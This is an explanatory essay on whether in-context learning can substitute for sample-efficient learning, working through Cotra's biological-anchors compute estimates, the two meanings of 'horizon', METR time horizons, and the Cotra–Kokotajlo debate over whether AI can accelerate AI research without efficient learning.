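# Can in-context learning stand in for efficient learning of new things, and what follows for transformative AI timelines?

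## What in-context learning is and what counts as learning something new

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, after which it can answer questions, translate or write software, depending on the prompt. In-context learning is a change in what the model can do that comes from the text in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. For example, someone who pastes in the rules of an obscure card game and then plays it against the model is relying on in-context learning.

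In-context learning matters to people who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Can learning from the prompt, combined with what a model absorbed in training, stand in for the human ability to master something new from little experience? If not, must AI gain that ability before it can greatly speed up AI research?

### Two routes to an ability

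The model consists of many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with the prompt to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights. In training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. These adjustments, called weight updates, remain after training. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and what it learned from them, including French vocabulary, is available in every later conversation.

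A prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and the change lasts only while the prompt is present. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how much a prompt can convey. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words.

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means further updating its weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. People usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples. Brown and colleagues hoped to close this gap with meta-learning, which trains a model on many learning problems so that it becomes a better learner. Nobody had to write these problems, because ordinary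 text is full of small tasks that repeat within a single passage. To predict such a passage well, a model has to pick up the pattern partway through, and Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use the term much more broadly in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, for every case in which earlier text improves later predictions. This includes working out that "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." On their view, learning from worked examples, which made GPT-3 famous, is a narrow part of a range that runs from simple memory to quite complex adaptation.

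### What GPT-3 did with a few examples

Few-shot prompting means giving a model a handful of worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case to complete. Brown and colleagues compared it with one-shot prompting (a single example) and zero-shot prompting (only an instruction), with no weight updates in any of the three. Some of their results:

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
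|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been cycled (% correct) | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a reversed word (% correct) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

BLEU scores a translation by how much it overlaps with human translations, and higher is better. "Many" means 64 sentence pairs for translation and 100 examples for the word puzzles.

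Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was not impressed by the translation results. In Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate between three forecasters, she discussed a model that sees a couple of English sentences with their French versions and then translates the next one. She said the model already knew both languages and learned from the examples only that its task was to translate.

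The results support her view. A single example sentence pair raised the French-to-English score by 12.5 points. One pair is too little to learn French from, so it must have shown the model what sort of output was wanted. Something similar happened on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with several, and Brown and colleagues attribute the gain to the examples showing that the answer is exactly one word long.

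The word puzzles fit her account less well. GPT-3 could hardly do them from an instruction alone, and such artificial exercises are unlikely to be common in its training text, so Brown and colleagues concluded that the model does seem to learn them from the prompt, though they could not be certain. Even if they are right, the model learned little, because it already had the English words and a person could state the rule in a sentence. A hundred examples did not help GPT-3 with reversed words, but it receives text in chunks that often span most of a word, so it may have failed because it handles letters poorly rather than because it could not learn the rule.

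### A ladder of newness

Brown and colleagues said they did not know whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task or helps it recognise one from training. They treated these as two ends of a spectrum and thought GPT-3's position on it varied by task. Newness is therefore a matter of degree. Something is newer the less of it the training data contained, and the harder it is to produce by lightly recombining that data. Five levels of newness cover most of the cases that forecasters argue about.

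| What the learner must do | Example | Where the missing piece comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a known task | Translate into French after seeing two sample pairs | The weights; the prompt only points to it |
| Recombine known skills | Turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably" | Skills from the weights, their combination from the examples |
| Apply new rules supplied in text | Play a party game from its written rules | The prompt states it outright |
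| Discover rules by trial | Play an unfamiliar video game without instructions | The learner's own moves and their results |
| Build a skill over weeks | Become useful on a company's large codebase | Long experience, much of which nobody wrote down |

The largest step is probably from learning rules that someone else has discovered and written down to finding the rules oneself. Someone playing a video game without instructions has to decide what to try and notice what the result rules out. A newcomer to a codebase has to do this again and again while remembering what they learned from last week's attempts. So a good score on word puzzles is weak evidence that a learner can master video games, and success at either is weak evidence that it can learn a codebase.

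It is hard to place a given performance on the ladder because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so it is very unlikely that the model had memorised the answers. A skill cannot be searched for in this way. Cotra granted in 2023 that one could teach GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, party games such as French Toast, but added that it might already know them. Lampinen and colleagues note that models sometimes do well even when the worked examples have random answers, which suggests that they are drawing on a task they learned in training.

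### Three measures of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Experience can be measured in examples, time or computation, and a learner can need little of one but a lot of another.

GPT-3 could look very efficient if we count only the examples it was given for a task. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, it needed fewer than eight examples per test to overtake BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. But GPT-3's training used far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, so it looks very inefficient once that text is included. Brown and colleagues listed this among its limitations.

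How much practice a learner needs is separate from how long it takes, because software can run in parallel. A program that needs a hundred times as many rounds of a game as a person may still finish first if a thousand copies play at once. This advantage disappears when practice depends on real-world events that can't be sped up. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* observes that an AI in a data centre cannot practise founding companies or leading political campaigns a billion times a day.

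Computation is a separate measure from both. One of the smaller GPT-3 models took about as much computation to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, despite having almost ten times as many parameters, because it was trained on far less text. A developer can often use fewer examples by using more computation on each one.

When forecasters call human learning efficient, they usually mean that people need few examples. Cotra's standard in the debate was a system that learns skills new to it from as few examples as a person would need. This measure matters most when examples are scarce, as they are at the frontier of any science. For a lab short of time, elapsed time may matter more, and the amount of computation will matter for its budget.

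### What counts as a human's prior training

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at a task and still generalise badly. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to the learner's priors (what it starts with), its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. A fair comparison between a person and a machine would hold priors and experience equal, but nobody agrees on how to do that.

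One side argues that people also come with a vast amount of pretraining. An adult who learns a board game in ten minutes draws on two decades of games, rules and conversation, and on an evolutionary history that the AI Futures Project puts at hundreds of millions of years of seeking mates and avoiding predators. On this view, a language model's training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so a quick-learning adult should be compared with a trained model given a prompt. Brown and colleagues lean the same way, remarking that it is unclear what humans learn from scratch.

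Cotra replies, crediting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that evolution shaped people to hunt antelope on the savannah, yet the same brain builds rockets and runs companies. If evolution is pretraining, it prepared people for something remote from modern office work, which makes human generalisation look more remarkable. Language models, by contrast, train on text that covers nearly every documented human discipline (Cotra calls this their "ancestral memory"). That leaves them less to learn in most existing jobs but gives them no such head start on things no one has yet written about.

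Her reply seems right about what the genome contains, since no ancestor practised rocketry. But it does not show that human efficiency took little search to produce, because evolution's long search may have produced a good learner rather than any particular knowledge. The AI Futures Project lists evolutionary history and better data efficiency as two separate human advantages, but the efficiency could itself be a result of that history.

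The origin of a learner's head start doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to give a job to a person or a model. They care only how much more experience each will need. But the origin is central to estimating what it would cost to build an efficient learner, because if humans' ability to learn efficiently took an immense search to produce, imitating it by brute force could be very expensive.

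### Two meanings of "horizon"

That cost estimate is where the word "horizon" enters the debate, and forecasters use it for two different quantities.

Effective horizon length is a property of training data that Cotra introduced in her 2020 forecasting model. Training involves testing whether a small change to a model makes it perform better or worse, and the effective horizon length is how much experience the model must process, on average, to get one data point on that question. She measured it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, because the right answer follows immediately, and long for running a company, because a decision may take months or years to prove good or bad. Noise and rare but important situations also lengthen it. The longer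 the horizon, the more computation each data point requires.

The time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, is a property of the tasks a finished model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from picking out a type of file (three seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator (eight hours), and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve,

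p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Horizons at 80% success came out four to six times shorter.

A four-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person four hours, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits. The model usually finishes much sooner, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two-minute tasks and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes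 to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The effective horizon of a model's training and the length of the tasks it can complete can vary independently. A model trained almost entirely on next-word prediction, with an effective horizon of about a second, might still complete a task that takes an engineer a day. The AI Futures Project suspects that short-horizon training causes models to struggle with long tasks, but this causal link is a hypothesis.

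METR's measure also doesn't track the upper rungs of the ladder very closely. Most of its tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed knew the field but were new to the particular task. In a side experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Much of the gap between contractors and maintainers presumably comes from what the maintainers had learned by working in the code, and a model can score a long time horizon without being able to learn that.

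## The case that transformative AI must learn efficiently and that this takes long-horizon training

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report that uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra argued that such a model would need to be able to master unfamiliar work through experience, the ability that separates the maintainers of a codebase from outside contractors. She thought the model would have to do this about as efficiently as a person, and that training it to do so might take an enormous amount of computation.

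In an interview, Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### The argument step by step

1. A transformative model must learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.
2. Gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary weight updates, is far less efficient than that and is not improving fast.
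3. So the ability will probably have to come from meta-learning.
4. In meta-learning a single data point is a whole attempt to learn something. It may last months or years of subjective time, which makes training very expensive.

Cotra's requirement that transformative AI learn about as efficiently as humans follows from the speed of change she had in mind. She saw two ways for a single model to multiply growth by ten. It could take over a wide range of jobs, which would require it to learn each new job about as quickly as the person it replaced. Or it could act as an automated scientist and speed up research so much that a resulting technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, raised growth within a couple of years. Human researchers could not keep up with such a scientist, so it would have to work out how a new field operates with very little help. On either path, the model would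 keep encountering things that its training data did not fully cover.

She still expected models without this ability, trained on short tasks, to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do, including customer service and routine coding. The requirement also assumes that one model must transform the world on its own. She told Filan that a set of specialised models might do it together, and sooner. In 2022 she largely dropped the requirement because she had decided that automating AI research would probably be enough.

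To show how much experience gradient descent takes, Cotra compared the leading systems of the time with people:

| System | Experience in training | Experience of a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (plays StarCraft) | 400,000 subjective years | A few years |
| OpenAI Five (plays Dota) | 7,000 subjective years | A few years |
| GPT-3 (predicts text) | About 3,000 subjective years of reading | Less than a lifetime |

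The StarCraft comparison is the most informative. Even if we count a professional player's whole earlier life as training, AlphaStar needed roughly ten thousand times as much experience. GPT-3's figure is harder to interpret, because its 3,000 years of reading gave it some knowledge of almost every subject, which no person has. All three figures also measure what it takes to turn an untrained network into a competent system, whereas someone who starts a new job adds one skill to the many they already have. A closer comparison would measure how much data an already capable model needs to learn one more skill.

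Cotra expected little improvement because researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more sample-efficient. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that better algorithms have since made training about three times as computationally efficient every year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of roughly 30% a year. This gives some reason to doubt that sample efficiency would improve slowly, but the retrospective does not measure sample efficiency.

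Even if gradient descent learns too slowly, it might be able to produce a model that learns faster, which is called meta-learning. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of different video games. The model would practise each game for a while, and gradient descent would then adjust the model's weights according to how well it had learned to play. After enough games, the model should have an internal way of learning that is better than gradient descent. In the simplest version, the weights stay fixed while the model practises, so its learning within each game is in-context learning.

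Cotra therefore left open the possibility that models could learn new things efficiently in context, but she thought developers would have to train for this deliberately, with long episodes. She gave little weight to GPT-3's few-shot prompting because a typical person could do most of the tasks in under a minute from the description alone.

The length of an episode sets the effective horizon. Cotra's examples in Filan's interview range from a ten-minute game of StarCraft to an animal's lifetime, in the case of evolution. She did not want to assume that horizons would stay short, since they had been growing. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 looked about seven seconds ahead, while the Dota and StarCraft systems of 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead. With meta-learning, nobody can tell which of two similar models learns better until both have had time to learn something.

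### What a longer horizon costs

Cotra estimated the computation needed for training with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α).

F is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The part in brackets is the number of data points, which depends on P, the number of parameters. She estimated K and α from the training of existing models, and her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

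The example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but smaller than that of a mouse, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula then gives

3,600 × 10¹¹ × (1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $200 million. The report's arithmetic mistakenly shows 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly $4 billion. The stated result of 2 × 10²⁵ follows from the 3 billion parameters she gives just before.

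The table below repeats the calculation for other horizons, with everything else unchanged. The last column repeats it for a model of the size she thought would be transformative, with 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (ten times her estimate for the human brain) and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

| Horizon | Video-game learner (FLOP) | Its cost | Transformative model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10²¹ | $65,000 | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
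| One hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $230 million | 2.3 × 10³⁴ |
| One month | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | $170 billion | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| One year | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | $2 trillion | 2.0 × 10³⁸ |

Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the training compute needed by about 30 million. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth in effective compute (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) at 3.6 times a year in Cotra's forecast and 10.7 times a year in reality. Growth would take more than thirteen years to cover that increase at her rate, and about seven at the actual rate.

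The formula assumes that a model needs the same number of data points whether each one lasts a second or a year. For the video-game learner, that means about 65 billion hour-long sessions, or over seven million years of play. Cotra set aside the problem of finding that many games, though she told Filan that a shortage of data and environments could delay transformative AI even after the computation became affordable. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run the games. A passage of hers quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* puts this in the same range as the computation needed to run the player, so including it would not change the estimate much.

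One input to Cotra's estimate soon needed revising. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to its 0.8th power. Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would therefore take ten times as much computation to train as Cotra had thought. This correction is large, but small compared with the difference between a training horizon of an hour and one of a month.

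### Why larger training runs have not tested the estimate

Frontier training runs have since passed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) puts the training computation for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a growth rate of 3.6 times a year for the computation available for training. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within two years.

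This alone is weak evidence about Cotra's estimate, because her 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be used for billions of hour-long attempts to learn a game. A language model trained with as much compute may use nearly all of it for next-token prediction, which has a horizon of about a second. If the model fails to learn new games, Cotra can reply that nobody trained it to. But if it succeeds, that would cast doubt on her claim that the ability requires long-horizon training, however much compute the run used.

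In 2020 Cotra did take the lack of good meta-learners as substantial evidence against one low estimate of training cost. That estimate assumed that the number of long episodes depends on the information in the genome, about 750 million bytes, rather than on the size of the network. The video-game learner would then cost less than $3 million to train, but researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways without producing anything like it. Their failure was not evidence against the $200 million estimate, because she thought nobody had a good reason to spend that much.

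The retrospective uses METR's results to rule out the hypothesis that a horizon of seconds is enough, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This mixes up the two meanings of "horizon". If a model learned mainly from one-second predictions and can now do an hour's work, that is some evidence that a short horizon is enough.

### Whether evolution is a guide to the horizon

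An hour might be enough for a video game, but Cotra considered months or years because she was reasoning from evolution. Bees, crows and octopuses can learn things that their ancestors never needed, and dogs can learn over months to guide the blind or herd sheep. She inferred that natural selection had improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. An animal's reproductive success takes about a generation to become clear, so it might take about that long to tell a better learner from a worse one. She called this a "naive" default and was not claiming that training would take as much computation as evolution did.

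This seems a weak argument for long horizons, because natural selection took a generation to act on any trait, even one that can be measured quickly. Good eyesight, for example, spread through differences in reproduction, but an optician can compare two people's eyesight in minutes. An engineer can likewise give two models a new game and compare their scores after an hour, as in Cotra's worked example. Reproduction is also a noisy test of learning, since a fast learner may still be killed by a predator. Cotra herself noted that designed environments could provide much cleaner tests.

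A better reason to expect long horizons is that some skills take a long time to learn. If a model has to keep improving for months, as the maintainers of a codebase do, a one-hour test may favour models that learn quickly at first but soon stop improving. How long the test must be depends on how well a model's first hour of learning predicts its progress over the following months, and we can't infer that from the length of a generation.

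A long episode also probably yields more than one data point. When a language model predicts the last page of a manual, every token is a small test of what it picked up from the earlier pages, so it gets immediate feedback on learning that spans the whole manual. GPT-3 acquired its in-context learning from this sort of data. But a manual records little of the trial and error behind it, so a model could become good at using explanations this way without becoming good at exploring an unfamiliar game.

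Cotra listed several other ways to shorten the horizon:

- **Feedback from people.** Parents praise a child for brushing its teeth, and the child doesn't have to wait decades to find out why it matters. Human overseers could reward a model in the same way for steps that they expect to pay off later.
- **Short steps of reasoning.** People reach long-term decisions through chains of small inferences. A model could learn to make the small inferences and then put them together.
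- **Generalisation.** A model that learns arithmetic on short numbers may find the rule that also works on long ones.
- **Simple long-term skills.** A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five played well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

For related reasons, a developer might add a little long-horizon training to a lot of short-horizon training. Cotra thought a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, because researchers would need time to learn how to use such methods.

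### Kokotajlo's objection

Cotra spread her probability over six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, rather than settling on one horizon. She also reserved some probability for the possibility that all six were too low.

| Hypothesis | Median estimate (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: based on what a brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
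| Short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome: long horizon, but few parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon (median 8.8 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (median one year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution: based on what all animal brains have computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later debated timelines with Cotra, thought this weighting was lopsided. He distinguished views that AI needs a lot of "special sauce", meaning a huge search or brilliant new insights, from views that it needs little. By his count, Cotra gave only 25% of the weight to the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, and the other 75% to hypotheses that need a lot of special sauce.

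He thought most arguments for special sauce were bad. In particular, he did not see why it should matter that evolution took millions of generations to produce something. He accepted that Cotra also had a legitimate argument, namely that transformative AI needs efficient learning and nobody knows how to provide it cheaply. But he pointed out that someone in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew, could have argued in much the same way that aeroplanes were far off, because nobody understood how to control one or what made flight efficient.

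The example shows that such arguments can fail, though not how often they do. It also suggests how this argument might fail. Early aeroplanes were much less efficient than birds but made up for it with engine power, and an AI developer might similarly make up for inefficient learning with more computation and data.

Kokotajlo's objection is weaker against the 5% Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis, because she had reasons for that figure that do not depend on long horizons. She estimated that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to age 32, only about ten times as many as were used to train AlphaStar, which cost around $1 million to train. If training a transformative model took little more than 10²⁴ FLOP, she would have expected some company to have built one, or at least to be earning far more from AI.

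The objection is stronger against the 20% she gave to short horizons. She went no higher mainly because of the argument that a transformative model must learn efficiently and that short-horizon training probably won't teach it to. Several researchers had told her it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the computation used in training. She was at first more sympathetic to the view that long-horizon training would dominate, but by the time she wrote the report she was very uncertain which view was right.

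## The case that AI research can be accelerated without efficient learning

In 2022 Cotra came to find short-horizon training more plausible because she had changed her view of what an AI must do to be transformative. She had seen no new evidence that models could learn efficiently. She had predicted in her report that nobody would soon find a way to train good learners with little compute, and she thought that prediction had held up.

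### A lower bar

Cotra now added a step before the automated scientist her report had described. She reasoned that an AI that did most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering would speed up AI progress many times over, and that the resulting better AI could automate the rest of science. For example, if researchers were ten years away from knowing how to train an AI scientist and suddenly gained AI developers that made the field ten times faster, they would get there in about a year.

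Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them and should take a smaller model. Cotra also thought that AI development suited models that learn inefficiently. Such models can train on a vast amount of code, including public repositories, companies' internal code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes and exercises that slightly smaller models generate. She thought code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Developers can also search by brute force, trying many small changes to a network's architecture or training procedure and keeping the ones that work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* lists similar conditions that make any research field easier to automate: many papers, open codebases and success that is easy to check.

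Her point about reasoning is only partly right. A finished program doesn't record the ideas its programmer tried and dropped, or why they failed, though keystroke recordings would capture some of this. But labs could automate AI development first even if it isn't much easier to automate than other office work. They know this work better than any other, have more data on it and have an obvious motive.

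With the lower bar, training appeared to need much less computation. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis had covered horizons from one to about 1,000 subjective seconds. She now gave significant weight to a horizon of about one second, as in a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain. Developers might still add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but she expected this to need far less data than the initial training. In her formula, shortening the horizon from 8.8 hours (the median of her medium-horizon hypothesis) to one second divides the computation by more than 30,000.

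Cotra still expected AI to eventually learn new skills efficiently, either through meta-learning or through an algorithm much better than gradient descent. But she now thought this would probably happen after coding models that learn inefficiently had massively accelerated AI research.

### The exchange over in-context learning

By November 2023, when she took part in *AI Timelines*, Cotra regarded a language model plus a lot of tinkering as the default route to transformative AI. But she still found in-context learning "quite subhuman" compared with particular skills such as coding, and it did not seem on track to match the way people learn from a few examples. She suspected this was connected to the failures of some early AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had found that its agents failed at tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin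 wallet.

She did not consider this weakness fatal, because training had already given models broad knowledge of human disciplines. Developers could also have a model reason aloud about what it should learn from its observations, save those lessons in an external memory and retrieve them when needed.

The notes preserve a lesson after the original experience has left the context window, but the model must still work out the right lesson and apply it when it reads the note later. A note that a test failed is of little use if the model never understood why. The notes therefore help more with forgetting than with poor learning. Cotra expected many small problems wherever a model had to take in a new development and act intelligently on it. She thought developers could overcome these problems, but only with larger models or more tinkering.

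Kokotajlo asked why in-context learning had to get much better, and said he would bet that GPT-4 was far better at it than GPT-3. GPT-4 was already good at coding, and he did not believe that getting from there to a remote engineer that thinks ten times as fast as a person would take ten years and 10,000 times as much training compute. He thought such an engineer would speed up AI research a lot even if all the scientists were still human. He found the abstract argument about learning plausible, but this example made him trust it a little less.

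Cotra thought a 10,000-fold gap sounded roughly right. It was less than two GPT generations, and since 2020 she had repeatedly expected impressive abilities in the lab to produce economic value sooner than they did. Kokotajlo attributed those delays to the time it takes to fix problems and find customers, not to a lack of ability in the models. He expected labs to use AI engineers on their own work much sooner than the rest of the economy would, and the delays Cotra saw in commercial products are weak evidence against that.

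It is less clear that an AI that thinks fast and codes well would be a fast engineer. The contractors in METR's side experiment were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers, so an AI ten times as fast as the contractors would work at between about half and twice the maintainers' pace. A lab could narrow the gap by training the model on its internal code, and it could run many copies. Even so, the AI would use up part of its speed advantage making up for what it had not learned about the lab's systems.

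### Why the two changes of mind are entangled

Kokotajlo thought Cotra had shortened her timelines mainly because she expected AI to speed up research before it could do everything, an effect the researcher Tom Davidson had modelled. Cotra replied that this was "heavily entangled" with her other change of mind, about whether meta-learning was necessary.

Cotra had expected models to need long-horizon training mainly so that they could learn efficiently. A model that only has to speed up machine-learning research has less need for efficient learning, and so for long-horizon training, because it can mostly do work that resembles its training and gives quick feedback.

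But if automating AI research did not speed up AI progress much, an AI would again have to master a wide range of work to be transformative. Efficient learning and the compute needed to train on long-horizon tasks would then matter as much as they did in 2020. Cotra's two changes of mind are therefore not independent reasons for a shorter forecast.

### Whether research stays close to the training data

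Cotra was relying on coding models that operate "pretty close to their training distributions", meaning on problems much like those they trained on. But the purpose of research is to find what nobody has found before, and the faster it goes, the sooner a model's training data is out of date. If AI makes research ten times faster and a lab trains a new model every six months, the field will change as much between models as it used to in five years.

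Some research tasks change more slowly than the field does. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* gives examples such as looking for suspicious logic in code, finding anomalies in data and raising the alarm when an experiment goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time. A lab can train a model to do them by generating many examples, or by recording what its researchers type and having the model imitate it. A model that is good at finding bugs should remain useful after the lab adopts a new architecture, though it may miss kinds of bug that only the new architecture produces.

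A changing field also produces fresh data, because every experiment leaves behind code and results. How much this helps depends on what kind of data is missing. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A lab short of quantity needs more data of the kind it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty, while a lab short of quality needs better demonstrations of the same skills. A lab short of coverage has no examples of some knowledge or skill. New research methods create a shortage of coverage, because there is no record of a method's use until somebody has used it. Forethought expects data bottlenecks to slow an explosive acceleration of AI but not prevent it.

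The hardest step for Cotra's argument may be inventing the efficient learner. One reader of her 2022 revision accepted that brute-force search could bring substantial progress in machine learning, but expected small tweaks to yield only the easier discoveries. To this reader, inventing an algorithm much more sample-efficient than gradient descent seemed more like the open-ended work that makes other sciences hard to automate. If so, models that learn inefficiently might speed up AI research for a while but stall before producing a better learner.

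This objection is weaker if people still choose the ideas and AI systems do the engineering to test them, as Kokotajlo imagined. People would then supply the learning that the models lack, but they would also limit the pace. If AI did 60% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only two and a half times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. Cotra expected coding models to take over more of the work, including more complex parts, perhaps quite rapidly but without a sudden jump. On that view, AI would take over the easily automated share first, and the speed-up would depend on how much of the rest requires learning something new.

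Erdil expected weak transfer to hold back AI's contribution to research. Transfer is the ability to use what was learned in one domain to learn another faster. Cotra thought labs could get around weak transfer by training models directly on machine-learning engineering.

### Whether computation is the bottleneck

Faster engineers may not help much if AI progress depends mainly on computation. Cotra had cited surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks as a reason to shorten her timelines, and another reader of her revision raised this objection by looking at recent benchmark records. Minerva, which held the record on a mathematics benchmark, was a version of PaLM fine-tuned with existing techniques. Chinchilla, which held the record on a broad test of knowledge, had the same design and used the same amount of training computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but its developers chose different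 settings after a careful analysis. The reader argued that in both cases mostly familiar methods had succeeded because of massive computation.

Minerva fits this description, but Chinchilla seems not to. It was trained with about as much computation as Gopher, so its advantage came from research into how to use a given amount of computation. That research also needed computation, but it shows that better choices can improve a model without a larger final training run.

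Oliver Habryka, who moderated *AI Timelines*, had a similar worry. He had the impression that recent progress came mostly from putting more computation into existing architectures, and asked how extra AI engineers would help. Erdil estimated that better algorithms were still doubling effective compute about once a year, though spending on computation contributed more. Kokotajlo credited algorithms with roughly half of all progress. Cotra pointed to engineering work that outsiders rarely notice, such as making long context windows affordable and splitting a training run efficiently across many chips. Habryka replied that doing such work ten times faster would not bring transformative AI ten times sooner, because it would not speed up the supply of chips.

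Kokotajlo agreed about the chips and said he meant tenfold faster progress in algorithms. He worked at OpenAI at the time and guessed that his team could work about ten times faster with the AI engineers he had described.

The effect on overall progress can be estimated by counting doublings of effective compute. Suppose that computation contributes c doublings a year and algorithms contribute a. If algorithmic progress becomes s times faster while computation grows as before, overall progress becomes

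(c + s·a) / (c + a)

times as fast. The table below uses the growth rates from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* for computation (3.6 times a year, so c is about 1.85) and, in the middle row, for algorithms.

| Contribution of algorithms | Overall speed-up if algorithms improve twice as fast | Overall speed-up if they improve ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling each year (Erdil) | 1.4 | 4.2 |
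| Tripling each year | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Half of all progress (Kokotajlo) | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal without any change in the supply of chips, but only if algorithmic progress becomes much faster. This is the weaker part of Kokotajlo's case, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists computation for large experiments and the time experiments take to run among potential bottlenecks. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones, since some new algorithms work well only at large scale. AI engineers would also run on some of the same chips.

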